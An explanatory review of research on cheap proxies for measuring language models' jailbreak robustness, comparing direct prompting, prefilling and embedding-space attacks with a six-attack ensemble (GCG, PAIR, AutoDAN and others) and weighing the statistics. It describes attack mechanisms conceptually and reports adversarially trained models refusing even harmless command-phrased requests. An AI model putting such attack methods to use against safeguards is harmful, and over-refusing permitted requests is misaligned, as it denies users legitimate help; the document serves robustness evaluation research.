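# Fast proxies for estimating the jailbreak robustness of language models

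## How jailbreak robustness is measured, and three cheap substitutes

Jailbreak robustness is a language model's ability to keep refusing harmful requests when someone tries to get round its safety training. Evaluators usually measure it by running many attacks against the model, which takes a great deal of computing time. In February 2025, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich examined whether a much faster test could predict the result. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (2025) compares the results of six attacks on 33 openly available models with those of three tests that take between one and five seconds per request. It found that a faster test can predict the result, at least for ranking. Sending each model the unaltered harmful request put the models in nearly the same order as the six attacks did (a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means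 an identical order) and took less than a thousandth of the computing time.

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a harmful request it should refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack as transforming a plain harmful request, such as one for help with a phishing website, into a different prompt with the same aim. A *judge* then takes the request and the model's answer and returns 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. People can be judges, but at scale the judge is usually another language model. The *attack success rate*, or ASR, is the share of harmful requests in a test set for which the attack gets a harmful answer. Chouldechova and colleagues consider the name misleading because the rate counts requests, not attempts. If an attack makes 500 attempts on a request, that request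 counts the same whether one attempt succeeds or all 500 do.

Attacks also differ in the access they need. In a *white-box* setting, the tester has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would change the output. In a *black-box* setting, the tester sends text and gets text back. Companies that host models usually allow only black-box access, and they often restrict even that. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a testing toolbox from the same Munich group, points out that a chat interface lets the user fill in messages but hides how the provider combines them into the model's input.

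### Why attacks are expensive

Most automated attacks search through text, which is hard to do efficiently. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10^90 possible strings of twenty tokens. Tokens are also discrete, so a search can't improve a string through small, continuous changes. It has to propose a candidate, run the model on it, and repeat.

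Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) appends a string of tokens to the request and improves it by swapping tokens. It uses gradients to find promising swaps, but has to run the model to confirm that a swap helps. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) let GCG consider 512 variants per step for up to 250 steps, or up to 128,000 variants per request. They also found that the search took much more computation than generating the answers. With Llama 3.1 8B as the target, one search step of the attack PAIR took as much computation as generating 35 answers of 256 tokens each. The equivalent was 45 answers for BEAST, 92 for GCG and 322 for AutoDAN.

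### The attack ensemble

These four attacks belong to the ensemble that Beyer and colleagues assembled to represent a determined attacker with a large computing budget. The ensemble's other two attacks require no new search on the target model.

| Attack | Principle | Candidate prompts per request |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Swaps tokens in an added string, with gradients as a guide | 250 |
| AmpleGCG | A separate language model, trained on strings that GCG found earlier, writes new ones in bulk | 200 |
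| Human-written templates | Places the request inside jailbreak texts that people composed | 112 |
| AutoDAN | A genetic algorithm recombines and mutates readable prompts | 100 |
| BEAST | Extends a readable string token by token and keeps the most promising versions | 40 |
| PAIR | A second language model rewrites the request in the light of the target's replies | 25 |

Together the six attacks produce 727 candidate prompts per request. (The appendix gives 114 human templates, while the main text gives 112.) The ensemble succeeds on a request if any of these prompts obtains a harmful answer. This standard is harsher than usual for some of the attacks. GCG and BEAST normally submit only their final prompt, but the Munich group also submitted every intermediate one.

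The test set consisted of 300 harmful requests from the version of AdvBench included in the HarmBench benchmark. Multiplying 33 models by 300 requests and 727 candidates gives about 7.2 million attempts, consistent with the reported "more than 7M". For each attempt, the model generated one answer greedily, meaning that it took the most probable token at every step. An attempt counted as a success only if both the HarmBench classifier, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 13B, and Meta's LlamaGuard 3 flagged the answer. Requiring both makes sense when every request has 727 chances of a mistaken verdict, though it can also discard real successes.

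Beyer and colleagues count 33 models, but their appendix describes 36, made up of 24 published models and twelve checkpoints (copies saved during training) that the group made from Llama 3 8B with two methods of safety training. The published models come from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Phi families and include ordinary chat models, versions hardened against attack, and versions tuned mainly for capability. Beyer and colleagues say all the models have fewer than ten billion parameters, but Mistral Nemo has 12 billion and Phi-4 has 14 billion. All are still far smaller than the largest systems that companies deploy.

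### What 727 attempts do to the scale

Counting a request as lost after any single success changes the meaning of the ASR. Suppose that each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All n attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.1% and n = 727 this comes to about 52%, so a model that is jailbroken by one attempt in a thousand would fail on about half of the requests. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give the example of p = 1%, where the chance of at least one success rises from 1% for a single attempt to about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 400. For this reason, Chouldechova and colleagues object to a published comparison of two attacks in which one could succeed with any of 392 answers per request and the other had only one answer.

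The attempts in the Munich ensemble are not independent, so the 52% is only an illustration. Two successive GCG candidates may differ by a single token, and if one fails the other probably fails too. The 200 strings from AmpleGCG all come from one generator, which was trained on attacks against Llama 2. In PAIR, by contrast, each rewrite draws on the replies to earlier ones, so the chance of success may rise as the attack goes on.

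Requests also differ in difficulty, which matters even when the attempts on any one request are independent. If every request has a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, 727 attempts break 52% of them. If instead a tenth of the requests have a rate of 1% and the rest cannot be broken, the average rate is still 0.1%, but the same 727 attempts break only about 10%. Because the formula's curve flattens as p grows, applying it to an average rate always gives a figure at least as high as the true one.

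Beyer and colleagues sent unmodified harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B many times each, with randomness in the answers switched on. One attempt per request gave an ASR of 12%. From that figure, the formula predicts 72% after ten attempts and practically 100% after a hundred, but the measured values were 31% after ten, 56% after a hundred and 71% after a thousand.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a better description by letting the success probability vary between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Under that assumption, the share of requests that survive N attempts, meaning that all N fail, shrinks in proportion to N^(−a) for large N. The exponent a is small if many requests have a success probability close to zero. This power law falls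 much more slowly than (1 − p)^N. In the Llama 3.1 figures, which fit the pattern, about 65% of the requests that survive ten attempts also survive a hundred, and about 65% of those that survive a hundred also survive a thousand.

For an evaluator comparing models, the main consequence is that weak models all score near 100% on the ensemble, while robust ones can still be told apart. Under the simple formula, two models with success rates of 0.5% and 2% per attempt score 97% and nearly 100% over 727 attempts, so a fourfold difference almost disappears. Two models with rates of 0.01% and 0.04% score 7% and 25%, so the same fourfold difference is easy to see. A test with one attempt per request has the opposite weakness, because robust models all score near zero on it. The two kinds of test can therefore give the same ranking even when their scores aren't linearly related, which affects the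 correlations that the Munich group found.

### Three cheap substitutes

A *proxy* is a fast test whose ASR is used to estimate the ensemble's ASR. Even a weak attack can be a useful proxy if it succeeds more often on the models that the ensemble breaks more often.

*Direct prompting* is the simplest of the three substitutes that Beyer and colleagues tried. The tester sends the harmful request unchanged, generates one answer with greedy decoding, and passes it to the judges. This works on any model that accepts text, even if the tester can only reach it through a company's servers.

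A *prefilling attack* also leaves the request unchanged, but the tester writes the opening words of the model's answer, so that it begins as though the model had already agreed. AdvBench supplies a suitable opening for each request. The attack can work because a language model generates each token based on all the tokens before it, including those in its own answer, and a refusal is less likely after a sentence of agreement. Prefilling takes no more work than direct prompting, since the tester only adds some words and lets the model continue.

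Prefilling requires control over the start of the model's turn. Anyone who runs an open model has that control, but for hosted models it depends on the provider and can change. When Beyer and colleagues called prefilling a realistic attack on some hosted models, Anthropic's Claude models allowed it, and Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it to developers for harmless purposes such as fixing the format of an answer. Claude 4.6 and later models no longer support prefilling, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note for an agent-building framework, so it is no longer a realistic attack on current Claude models.

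An *embedding-space attack* needs the most access to the model. A language model uses a table to convert each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The attack skips the table and adjusts the numbers directly. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) identified this as a threat to open models, whose weights anyone can download. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) developed the method in full.

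Let x stand for the embeddings of the harmful request, e for some extra vectors that the attacker appends to them, F for the model and y for an affirmative target, that is, an opening sentence in which the model agrees to help. The loss L is low when the model finds y a probable reply and high when it does not. The attack looks for the vectors e that minimise

L(F(x ‖ e), y),

where ‖ means that e follows x in the input. It gets there by repeating one small step,

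e_new = e − η · sign(∇L),

in which ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to e, and η is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction in which each number should move, up or down. Schwinn and colleagues tried several variants of gradient descent and found this one the most stable. The weights of the model stay fixed throughout, and the attack sets no limit on how far e may travel. Prefilling and the embedding attack thus aim at the same kind of opening sentence, but in prefilling the tester writes the sentence, and in the embedding attack the tester alters the input until the model writes it.

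The method is fast because it searches a continuous space. One forward and one backward pass through the model give a useful direction for changing every number in e at once, so the attack doesn't have to test hundreds of alternatives. Schwinn and colleagues needed nine steps on average to get an affirmative response. Across five models, their attack took between 1.1 and 1.4 seconds on average, compared with more than 1,300 seconds for GCG.

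An embedding attack produces vectors that do not correspond to text. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens corresponds to 32,000 points in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the optimised vectors end up somewhere between or beyond those points. Schwinn and colleagues report, in agreement with earlier work, that the attack stops working when they round each vector to the nearest real token. A successful embedding attack therefore shows that some input to the network leads to a harmful answer, but not that a user could type such an input. Attacks that search over tokens can have a milder form of this problem, because some token sequences never arise when a model splits ordinary text into tokens. *AdversariaLLM* reports that existing filters for such sequences missed some in 94% of 3,000 GCG runs.

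At full strength, the embedding attack of Schwinn and colleagues succeeded on every request for all five models in their comparison, using 200 steps for ordinary models and 2,000 for two specially hardened ones. The full-strength attack therefore cannot rank these models, so a proxy has to use a weaker version. Anyone repeating the measurement needs to know how much weaker, but the list of proxy settings in Beyer and colleagues covers direct prompting and prefilling, not the embedding attack.

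### The size of the saving

Beyer and colleagues measured the time per request for every test on an Nvidia H100, a processor common in AI data centres. The other figures in the table are calculated from those times by multiplication and division.

| Test | Access needed | Time per request | Time for 300 requests | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack ensemble | Gradients for GCG, text alone for some of the others | 1,731 seconds | about 144 hours | – |
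| Direct prompting | Text in, text out | about 1 second | 5 minutes | about 1,700-fold |
| Prefilling | Control over the start of the answer | about 1 second | 5 minutes | about 1,700-fold |
| Embedding-space attack | Weights and gradients | about 5 seconds | 25 minutes | about 350-fold |

The group reports in its summary that the proxies reduce computing time by three orders of magnitude. Direct prompting and prefilling achieve this, but the embedding attack falls somewhat short. Running the ensemble on all 33 models would take roughly 4,800 hours on one processor, or more than six months, if the average time per model holds for all of them. Direct prompting would take under three hours for the same models.

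*AdversariaLLM* tracks three measures of effort (queries to the model, elapsed time and arithmetic operations) because attacks compare differently on each. The ensemble uses 727 times as many judged answers as direct prompting, and the ratio in elapsed time is more than twice that. Much of the difference between the two ratios plausibly comes from the time the ensemble spends on its search and from the ease of running plain requests in large batches. The saving from a substitute would differ between a team that pays by the query to test a hosted model and a team that runs an open model on its own hardware, although direct prompting would save both a lot.

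## How well the cheap tests predicted the expensive one

An evaluator might use a proxy to rank models by robustness, for instance to choose the safest of five candidates. An evaluator might also use one to estimate a single model's ensemble ASR, for instance to say that a determined attacker would get harmful answers to 60% of requests. Estimating the ASR is harder, because a proxy can rank every model correctly and still give poor estimates. Beyer and colleagues found good evidence that proxies can rank models, but much weaker evidence that they can estimate a model's ASR.

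### Measuring agreement

Five invented models show how the two can come apart.

| Invented model | Proxy ASR | Ensemble ASR |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 10% |
| B | 1% | 40% |
| C | 2% | 70% |
| D | 4% | 90% |
| E | 40% | 100% |

*Pearson's correlation* measures how closely the points lie on a straight line. If x is a model's proxy ASR, y its ensemble ASR, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all models, then

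r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²).

The result is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 if there is no linear trend. For the invented models it is 0.64. The best-fitting line predicts an ensemble ASR of 49% for model A, whose true figure is 10%, and 104% for model E, which is impossible.

*Spearman's correlation* applies the same formula to the models' ranks instead of their scores. *Kendall's correlation* looks at pairs of models. If C pairs have the same order on both tests and D pairs have opposite orders, then without ties

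τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations are both 1 for the invented models, because the order is the same in both columns. If B and C swapped proxy scores, one of the ten pairs would be in the wrong order, and Spearman's correlation would fall to 0.9 and Kendall's to 0.8. Kendall's τ is usually lower than Spearman's correlation but easier to interpret, because the share of pairs in the wrong order is (1 − τ)/2.

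When a proxy ranks the models in exactly the same order as the full ensemble, a rising curve passes through all the points, and an evaluator could use it to convert a proxy score into an ensemble ASR. But finding the curve requires models that have already been tested on the full ensemble, and a new model may not fall on it.

### Results across model families

Direct prompting gave the best ranking in the comparison across six model families. The last column of the table is calculated from Kendall's correlation, ignoring ties.

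| Proxy | Spearman | Kendall | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.94 | 0.83 | about 1 in 12 |
| Embedding-space attack | 0.90 | 0.73 | about 1 in 7 |
| Prefilling | 0.79 | 0.61 | about 1 in 5 |

A random ordering would get half of the pairs wrong, so even prefilling is quite informative. The study's 24 published models form 276 pairs. At these error rates, direct prompting would put about 23 of those pairs in the wrong order, and prefilling about 54.

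These figures make the tests look more useful than they would be in practice, because a test can achieve them by sorting models only coarsely. Suppose a test divides 24 models correctly into three tiers of eight but gives every model in a tier the same score. It can't distinguish between models in the same tier, yet its Spearman correlation with the true order is 0.94 and its Kendall correlation, adjusted for ties, is 0.83. Direct prompting has the same two values. It may well do more than sort models into three tiers, but we can't tell from the coefficients alone.

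### Variants of one model

Models are relatively easy to rank when some are very weak and others very robust. Developers more often have to choose between versions of the same model, which may differ less in robustness. The Munich group therefore looked separately at Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, two popular models with many versions.

Among the Llama 3 8B variants, direct prompting had a Pearson correlation of only 0.62 with the ensemble, but its rank correlation was at least as high as those of the other two proxies. The typical error of the best-fitting line is √(1 − r²) times the error from guessing the group's average for every model. Here that factor is 0.78, so direct prompting would remove only about a fifth of the error, which is little help in estimating an ASR. It is better at ranking the same models, as in the invented example.

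### Checkpoints from safety training

A fast test would be especially useful during safety training, when a developer wants to know whether the model is getting more robust but can't run the full ensemble every few steps. The group tried this on its Llama 3 8B checkpoints, which came from two training methods.

The first was circuit-breaker training, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, proposed as an alternative to training a model on refusals. It acts on the model's representations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. The method uses one set of harmful texts and one set of texts that the model should go on handling as before. For a harmful text, let h₀ be the original model's representation and h that of the model in training. The loss is

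max(0, cos(h₀, h)),

where the cosine is 1 if the two representations point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Training pushes the cosine down to zero, which disrupts the processing that would otherwise lead to a harmful answer. For the other texts, the loss is the distance between h₀ and h, so training keeps the two close together. The weight shifts gradually from the first loss to the second. In the original experiments the whole procedure took 150 steps and about twenty minutes on one processor.

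Zou and colleagues tested the effect on Llama 3 8B with requests from HarmBench. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 12.4% to 1.2% for direct prompting, from 44.5% to 2.5% for GCG, from 84.9% to 3.3% for prefilling and from 80.4% to 9.6% for an embedding attack. Any of the three proxies (direct prompting, prefilling and the embedding attack) would have detected an improvement this large. Distinguishing two neighbouring checkpoints is harder, particularly with direct prompting, because its ASR fell by only about eleven percentage points over the whole of training.

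The second method was continuous adversarial training, or CAT, from Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. Adversarial training attacks the model during training and teaches it to respond safely to the attacked inputs. With text attacks this is slow. CAT instead adds a small vector to the embedding of each token in a harmful request x and uses gradients to find the additions δ that make a harmful reply ŷ most likely. It then updates the model's weights to minimise

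−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ),

where p is the probability that the model gives to a reply and y is a refusal. This makes the refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely. A third term, computed on ordinary conversations, keeps the model from refusing everything. Each attack takes ten forward and ten backward passes through the model, compared with 2,565 forward and five backward passes in R2D2, an earlier training method that uses GCG.

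CAT trains on altered embeddings instead of jailbreak prompts, according to *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026). It closely resembles the embedding-space proxy, except that CAT limits the size of the alterations and the proxy does not. A model trained against one kind of embedding attack may resist another kind better than it resists text attacks, in which case the proxy would overstate its robustness. A later method, MixAT, adds some text attacks to the training and has a similar running time, according to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026).

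Direct prompting has a different weakness. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their trained models, and one trained with R2D2, tended to refuse requests phrased as commands, as in the training data, but would answer the same requests when the user asked politely. This happened even with harmless requests. The Munich study took its test requests from AdvBench, which also consists largely of commands, so a checkpoint could reach a very low direct ASR partly by learning to refuse that style of request.

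Beyer and colleagues report that all three proxies correlated strongly with the ensemble over the course of CAT, but for lack of time and computing resources they compared only four checkpoints. Four models can be ordered in 24 ways, so a proxy unrelated to robustness would get the order exactly right about 4% of the time. Moreover, any two quantities that fall steadily during training will have a perfect rank correlation. Xhonneux and colleagues had earlier found a Pearson correlation of 0.99 between the loss of an embedding attack and that of GCG, but they too seem to have compared only four models, since the standard test gives their p-value of 0.0075 for that number.

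It is also unclear from the checkpoint results which proxy is best for monitoring training, because the study's main text contradicts one of its figure captions on whether direct prompting ranks checkpoints better than the other proxies do.

### Why the weakest attack ranks best

Surprisingly, direct prompting predicted best even though it hardly works as an attack, with an ASR below 5% for most models. A simple model of refusal shows how such a weak attack can still rank language models well. Suppose that each language model has a certain level of resistance, that the difficulty of requests is normally distributed, and that the ensemble always adds 2.5 standard deviations of pressure. Direct ASR and ensemble ASR would then correspond as follows.

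| Direct ASR | Ensemble ASR |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 28% |
| 1% | 57% |
| 5% | 80% |
| 20% | 95% |
| 50% | 99% |

Direct ASR ranks the models in the same order as ensemble ASR, but most of the differences in ensemble ASR lie within the first five percentage points of direct ASR. A straight line can't describe this relationship, but a ranking works as long as the small differences between low direct ASRs are real. The result in this example depends mostly on the assumption that the ensemble adds equal pressure for every model. A defence that stopped plain requests but did little against rewritten ones would violate that assumption.

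Prefilling probably ranks models less accurately because it also measures whether a model can stop a harmful answer it has already begun. In the tests by Zou and colleagues, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B without circuit breakers differed greatly under direct prompting (57.8% and 12.4%) and under GCG (88.7% and 44.5%), but much less under prefilling (95.0% and 84.9%). A model can be fairly good at refusing but bad at stopping an answer midway, and most attacks in the ensemble depend more on whether the model refuses in the first place.

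### How many requests a ranking needs

The number of requests matters a great deal when most scores are below 5%. Beyer and colleagues varied this number and found that direct prompting could rank the models once the test had about 50 requests or more. That is surprisingly few, because with 50 requests the only possible scores below 5% are 0%, 2% and 4%, and many models must therefore tie.

A model that would comply with 1% of all requests of the kind in the test has a 0.99^50, or about 61%, chance of refusing every request in a random sample of 50. With 300 requests, the number in the main experiment, the chance is about 5%. A score of zero on 50 requests is therefore weak evidence of robustness, because it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Greedy decoding doesn't remove this uncertainty. It makes the model's answer to a given request repeatable, but a different sample of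 requests could still give a different score.

Two models with true rates of 1% and 3% illustrate the effect on rankings. If each is tested on its own random sample of 50 requests, the test puts them in the right order 62% of the time, gives them equal scores 26% of the time and reverses them 12% of the time. With 300 requests each, the order is right about 95% of the time. Giving both models the same requests, as the Munich group did, may reduce the noise somewhat. The finding that 50 requests are enough can still be correct for the overall ranking of a varied set of models, because most pairs are further apart than these two. But it is little evidence that the test can correctly order two robust models with similar scores.

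Small tests are common in this field. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that some use only 40 to 50 prompts and that researchers rarely report the uncertainty. They calculate that even with 150 attempts, 75 successes leave a 95% interval of 41.7% to 58.3% for the success rate.

Mistakes by the judges add to the uncertainty. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by a team that included members of the Munich group, compared four automatic judges, including both from the proxy study, with human labels on more than 6,000 answers from five kinds of attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. People labelled only answers that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, so the four judges would do better on a sample that included plain refusals.

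Judging errors affect the ensemble more than direct prompting because the ensemble produces 727 answers per request, though requiring both judges to agree helps. These errors can raise the correlations as well as lower them. If one model's writing style tends to mislead the judges, its proxy ASR and ensemble ASR may both come out too high, making the two tests appear to agree about its robustness.

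### The headline figures

The study's abstract gives a Pearson correlation of 0.87 and a Spearman correlation of 0.94 for direct prompting and embedding-space attacks together. In the abstract of the ICLR 2025 workshop version, Beyer and colleagues report 0.86 and 0.97. Neither abstract attributes both numbers to a single proxy. The 0.94 matches direct prompting's rank correlation across the model families. The 0.87 more likely belongs to the embedding attack, because direct prompting's low scores fit a line poorly. Attributing both numbers to direct prompting would make it seem better at estimating the ensemble ASR than the rest of the evidence suggests.

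With a Pearson correlation of 0.87, the typical error is still about half the error from guessing the average for every model, by the same calculation as for the Llama 3 variants. If the ensemble ASRs had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the estimates would typically be off by about 15.

The study's text gives the correlations without confidence intervals. With 20 independent models, the approximate 95% interval would be 0.85 to 0.98 for a correlation of 0.94, and 0.76 to 0.96 for a correlation of 0.90. The change from 0.94 to 0.97 between versions is small by comparison, and the lead of direct prompting over the embedding attack could be due to chance. Because both proxies ran on the same models, a paired comparison could test this difference more precisely than the two separate intervals can. The models are also not independent, since many are variants of a few base models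 and twelve are checkpoints of Llama 3 8B, yet each counts as a separate point. Related models tend to behave alike, so realistic intervals would probably be wider.

The study also lacks a test of prediction on unseen models. Such a test would fit a curve to all but one model family, use it to estimate the ensemble ASR of each model in the held-out family, and compare the estimates with the measured values. Repeating this for every family would give a typical error in percentage points, which an evaluator needs before using a proxy score to estimate a new model's ensemble ASR.

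## Whether the prediction holds for other attacks and other models

A proxy can predict the results of attacks it doesn't contain only if models differ mainly in one respect, a general resistance to jailbreaks. Let θ stand for a model's resistance and s_j for the success rate of attack j against it. The premise is that

s_j = f_j(θ),

where each attack has its own function f_j and every f_j falls as θ rises. Attacks can then differ greatly in strength and still put all models in the same order, apart from sampling noise. If models instead have several separate kinds of resistance, the right order depends on the attack. The Munich study's high rank correlations fit the premise, but they all come from one set of six attacks.

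Research on how models refuse gives some reason to believe the premise. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) took a model's average internal state on harmful requests and subtracted its average on harmless ones. The difference is a direction in the space of the model's internal values, called the refusal direction. When they removed it from Llama 3 8B, the share of plain harmful requests that the model answered rose from 2.5% to 92%. Six quite different jailbreaks also weakened activity along this direction in most cases, by up to 83%. If most jailbreaks work by suppressing this activity, a model's resistance may depend largely on how strong the activity is. But an attack could suppress it more in one model than another, so the premise still has to be checked against attack results.

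### Eleven attacks on 65 versions of one model

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven attacks on 65 closely related models. Sixty-four were versions of Llama 3 8B that had been made to forget hazardous biology, with eight checkpoints from each of eight methods, and the other was a published model. The attacks were meant to bring the knowledge back. Five searched for text, including versions of GCG, BEAST and PAIR, and six tampered with the model itself by changing its embeddings, internal values or weights. The measure of success was the gain in accuracy on a multiple-choice biology test, so the experiment concerned hidden knowledge more than refusal.

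The group used principal component analysis, which looks for a few combinations of attacks that account for most of the differences between models. It took three components to explain 89% of the variation across the eleven attacks. The main division was between fine-tuning on biology papers, which changes the weights, and all the other attacks. The text attacks correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.78 to 0.97, so a single dimension is a fair approximation for text attacks on these models. However, the models are unusually alike, since 64 of them come from eight training runs on the same original model.

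The embedding attack correlated well with the best text attack on each model, which supports its use as a proxy. None of the eleven attacks corresponds to direct prompting, the best predictor in the Munich study. The group also tried a proprietary attack from the UK AI Security Institute, whose details most of the team did not know. Correlations with this attack were weaker, and the clearest that remained came from deleting unimportant weights and from fine-tuning on harmless text, not from the embedding attack. Predictions also weakened when the test questions changed. Success on the original biology test did little to predict results on a different biology test from the institute, once the group had accounted for the general correlation between the two.

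Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with actual jailbreaks on nine published versions of Llama 3 8B, eight trained to refuse and one trained to comply with everything. Three components now explained 96% of the variation, but a high share is easier to reach with nine models because they allow at most eight components. They found no clear correlation between tampering attacks and text attacks, and attributed this to the small sample. With nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. Tampering attacks did correlate well with Cascade, a proprietary attack that works over several turns of conversation. This is encouraging because the tampering attacks used single turns, but it is hard to give the result much weight with so few models.

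### Predicting and bounding

An evaluator may need only an upper bound on how often text attacks will succeed, if a fast test can provide one. Unlike a prediction, an upper bound can be well above the true rate and still be valid.

Che and colleagues used fine-tuning to get a bound of this kind. The stronger of two fine-tuning attacks on each model matched or beat the best of five text attacks on 64 of the 65 models. By their count, each fine-tuning attack needed 1 to 16 forward and backward passes, compared with more than 5,000 forward passes for GCG. Against the UK institute's attack, the bound held for 60 of the 65 models. The bound is therefore empirical and has known exceptions, and untried attacks could produce more.

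A bound can also be too loose to be useful. On the best checkpoint trained with representation rerouting, the forgetting method behind circuit breakers, the strongest text attack reached an accuracy of 28%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, while the strongest tampering attack reached 66%. Another forgetting method, RMU, was less robust to text attacks (34%) but more robust to tampering (57%). Tampering accuracy was therefore higher than text accuracy for both methods, but ranking the methods by it reverses their order under text attacks.

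Direct prompting, by contrast, gives only a lower bound on how often an attacker could succeed. If a model answers 3% of plain requests, an attacker who can also rephrase them will succeed on at least 3%, and possibly on all of them. Any other successful text attack, including the full ensemble, also gives only a lower bound. To get an upper bound, the tester has to use a method stronger than any the attacker has, which usually requires the weights or a service that allows fine-tuning.

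### Predicting a long test from a short one

In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) examined a much more varied set of 79 models, including large commercial ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They wanted to predict each model's ASR on 2,622 fixed prompts from its answers to a few of those prompts, which they call probes. Their method also uses answers from models already tested on all the prompts.

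An embedding model first turns every answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar content get similar numbers. If μ_i is the table of these numbers for model i on m probes, the distance between two models is

D = ‖μ_i − μ_k‖ / √m.

The method then places all the models in an eight-dimensional space that preserves these distances as well as possible, and uses the tested models to learn how ASR varies with position. A new model that answers like several easily jailbroken ones gets a high predicted ASR. The final estimate is a weighted average of this prediction and the new model's measured ASR on the probes. The measured ASR received an average weight of 17% with one probe and 84% with 50.

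In each of 200 trials, the group learned from 50 models and tried to identify which of the other 29 were in the most susceptible quarter of all models. They scored the results by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged models that belong to the susceptible quarter, and recall is the share of that quarter that the method flags. The area is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.25 for a random one. With 50 probes, the combined method reached 0.94 and position alone reached 0.87.

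Most of that 0.94 comes from scoring the 50 answers alone. At 50 probes, adding the other models' answers reduced the average error in the predicted ASR by only 0.3 percentage points. The reduction was 2.4 points at ten probes and 5.2 at five. Adding those answers is therefore most useful when a tester can run very few probes. Using fewer probes would matter only for a large number of models or configurations, since running 50 already takes little compute.

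Helm and colleagues also tried the Rasch model, a standard tool from educational testing, which amounts to the one-dimension premise with a particular curve. It gives each model a susceptibility a and each probe a difficulty b, and sets the probability of a harmful answer at

1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

With ten or more probes, this predicted ASR better than position in the eight-dimensional space did. Combining both with the simple score was more accurate still, and at five probes it cut the average error from 12.5 points for the Rasch model alone to 10.8. So one number per model captures a great deal, but the content of the answers improves the prediction. Even answers to harmless probes predicted ASR about as well as answers to a typical category of harmful ones, so a model's general way of answering seems related to how often attacks on it succeed.

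These results are weaker support for proxies than the figure of 0.94 suggests, because the short test is a random sample of the long one. When 50 of the 2,622 prompts are used to predict a model's score on the full set, the error comes mainly from sampling, whereas the Munich group used plain requests to predict the outcome of searches that adapt to the model. The probes were also jailbreak prompts themselves, taken from the last turns of adversarial conversations. Many models complied with them fairly often, so each answer is more informative than the answer to a plain request that nearly every model refuses. The main results also count any answer of at least ten characters without a stock refusal phrase as a success, although a language-model judge gave similar results.

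### Models that change places

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of two models swapping places in the robustness ranking when the attack changed, which could not happen if the one-dimension premise held exactly. The models were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with extra safety training by reinforcement learning. Each attack had up to ten steps per request, and the whole experiment was repeated with ten random seeds. The table also shows three successive training stages of Tulu 3 8B. "Templates" is an attack that picks from a set of ready-made disguises for the request.

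| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| Tulu 3, trained on example answers | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Tulu 3, after preference training | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Tulu 3, after final reinforcement learning | 54% | 79% | 90% |

Safety training made the Qwen model more resistant to PAIR and much less resistant to GCG. These differences are many times larger than the reported uncertainty of about two percentage points, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute them to the training data, which consisted of adversarial prompts in ordinary language. PAIR writes such prompts, while GCG produces strings of tokens unlike anything in the data.

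The Tulu stages, by contrast, kept the same order under all three attacks. Across all nine models that the group attacked directly, 28 of the 36 pairs have the same order under GCG and PAIR, six have opposite orders, and two are tied under PAIR. Five of the six reversals involve Qwen3-4B, and two of those depend on a single percentage point. These results show a general dimension of resistance, but one unusual model can be badly out of place on it, and an overall correlation doesn't identify which model that will be.

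Such a reversal may not carry over to an ensemble. An ensemble of these three attacks would succeed at least as often as its best member, so at least 98% of the time against Qwen3-4B and at least 83% against the safety-trained version. It would probably rank the safety-trained version as more robust or show almost no difference. A proxy that behaved like PAIR would then rank the two models correctly, but one that behaved like GCG would not.

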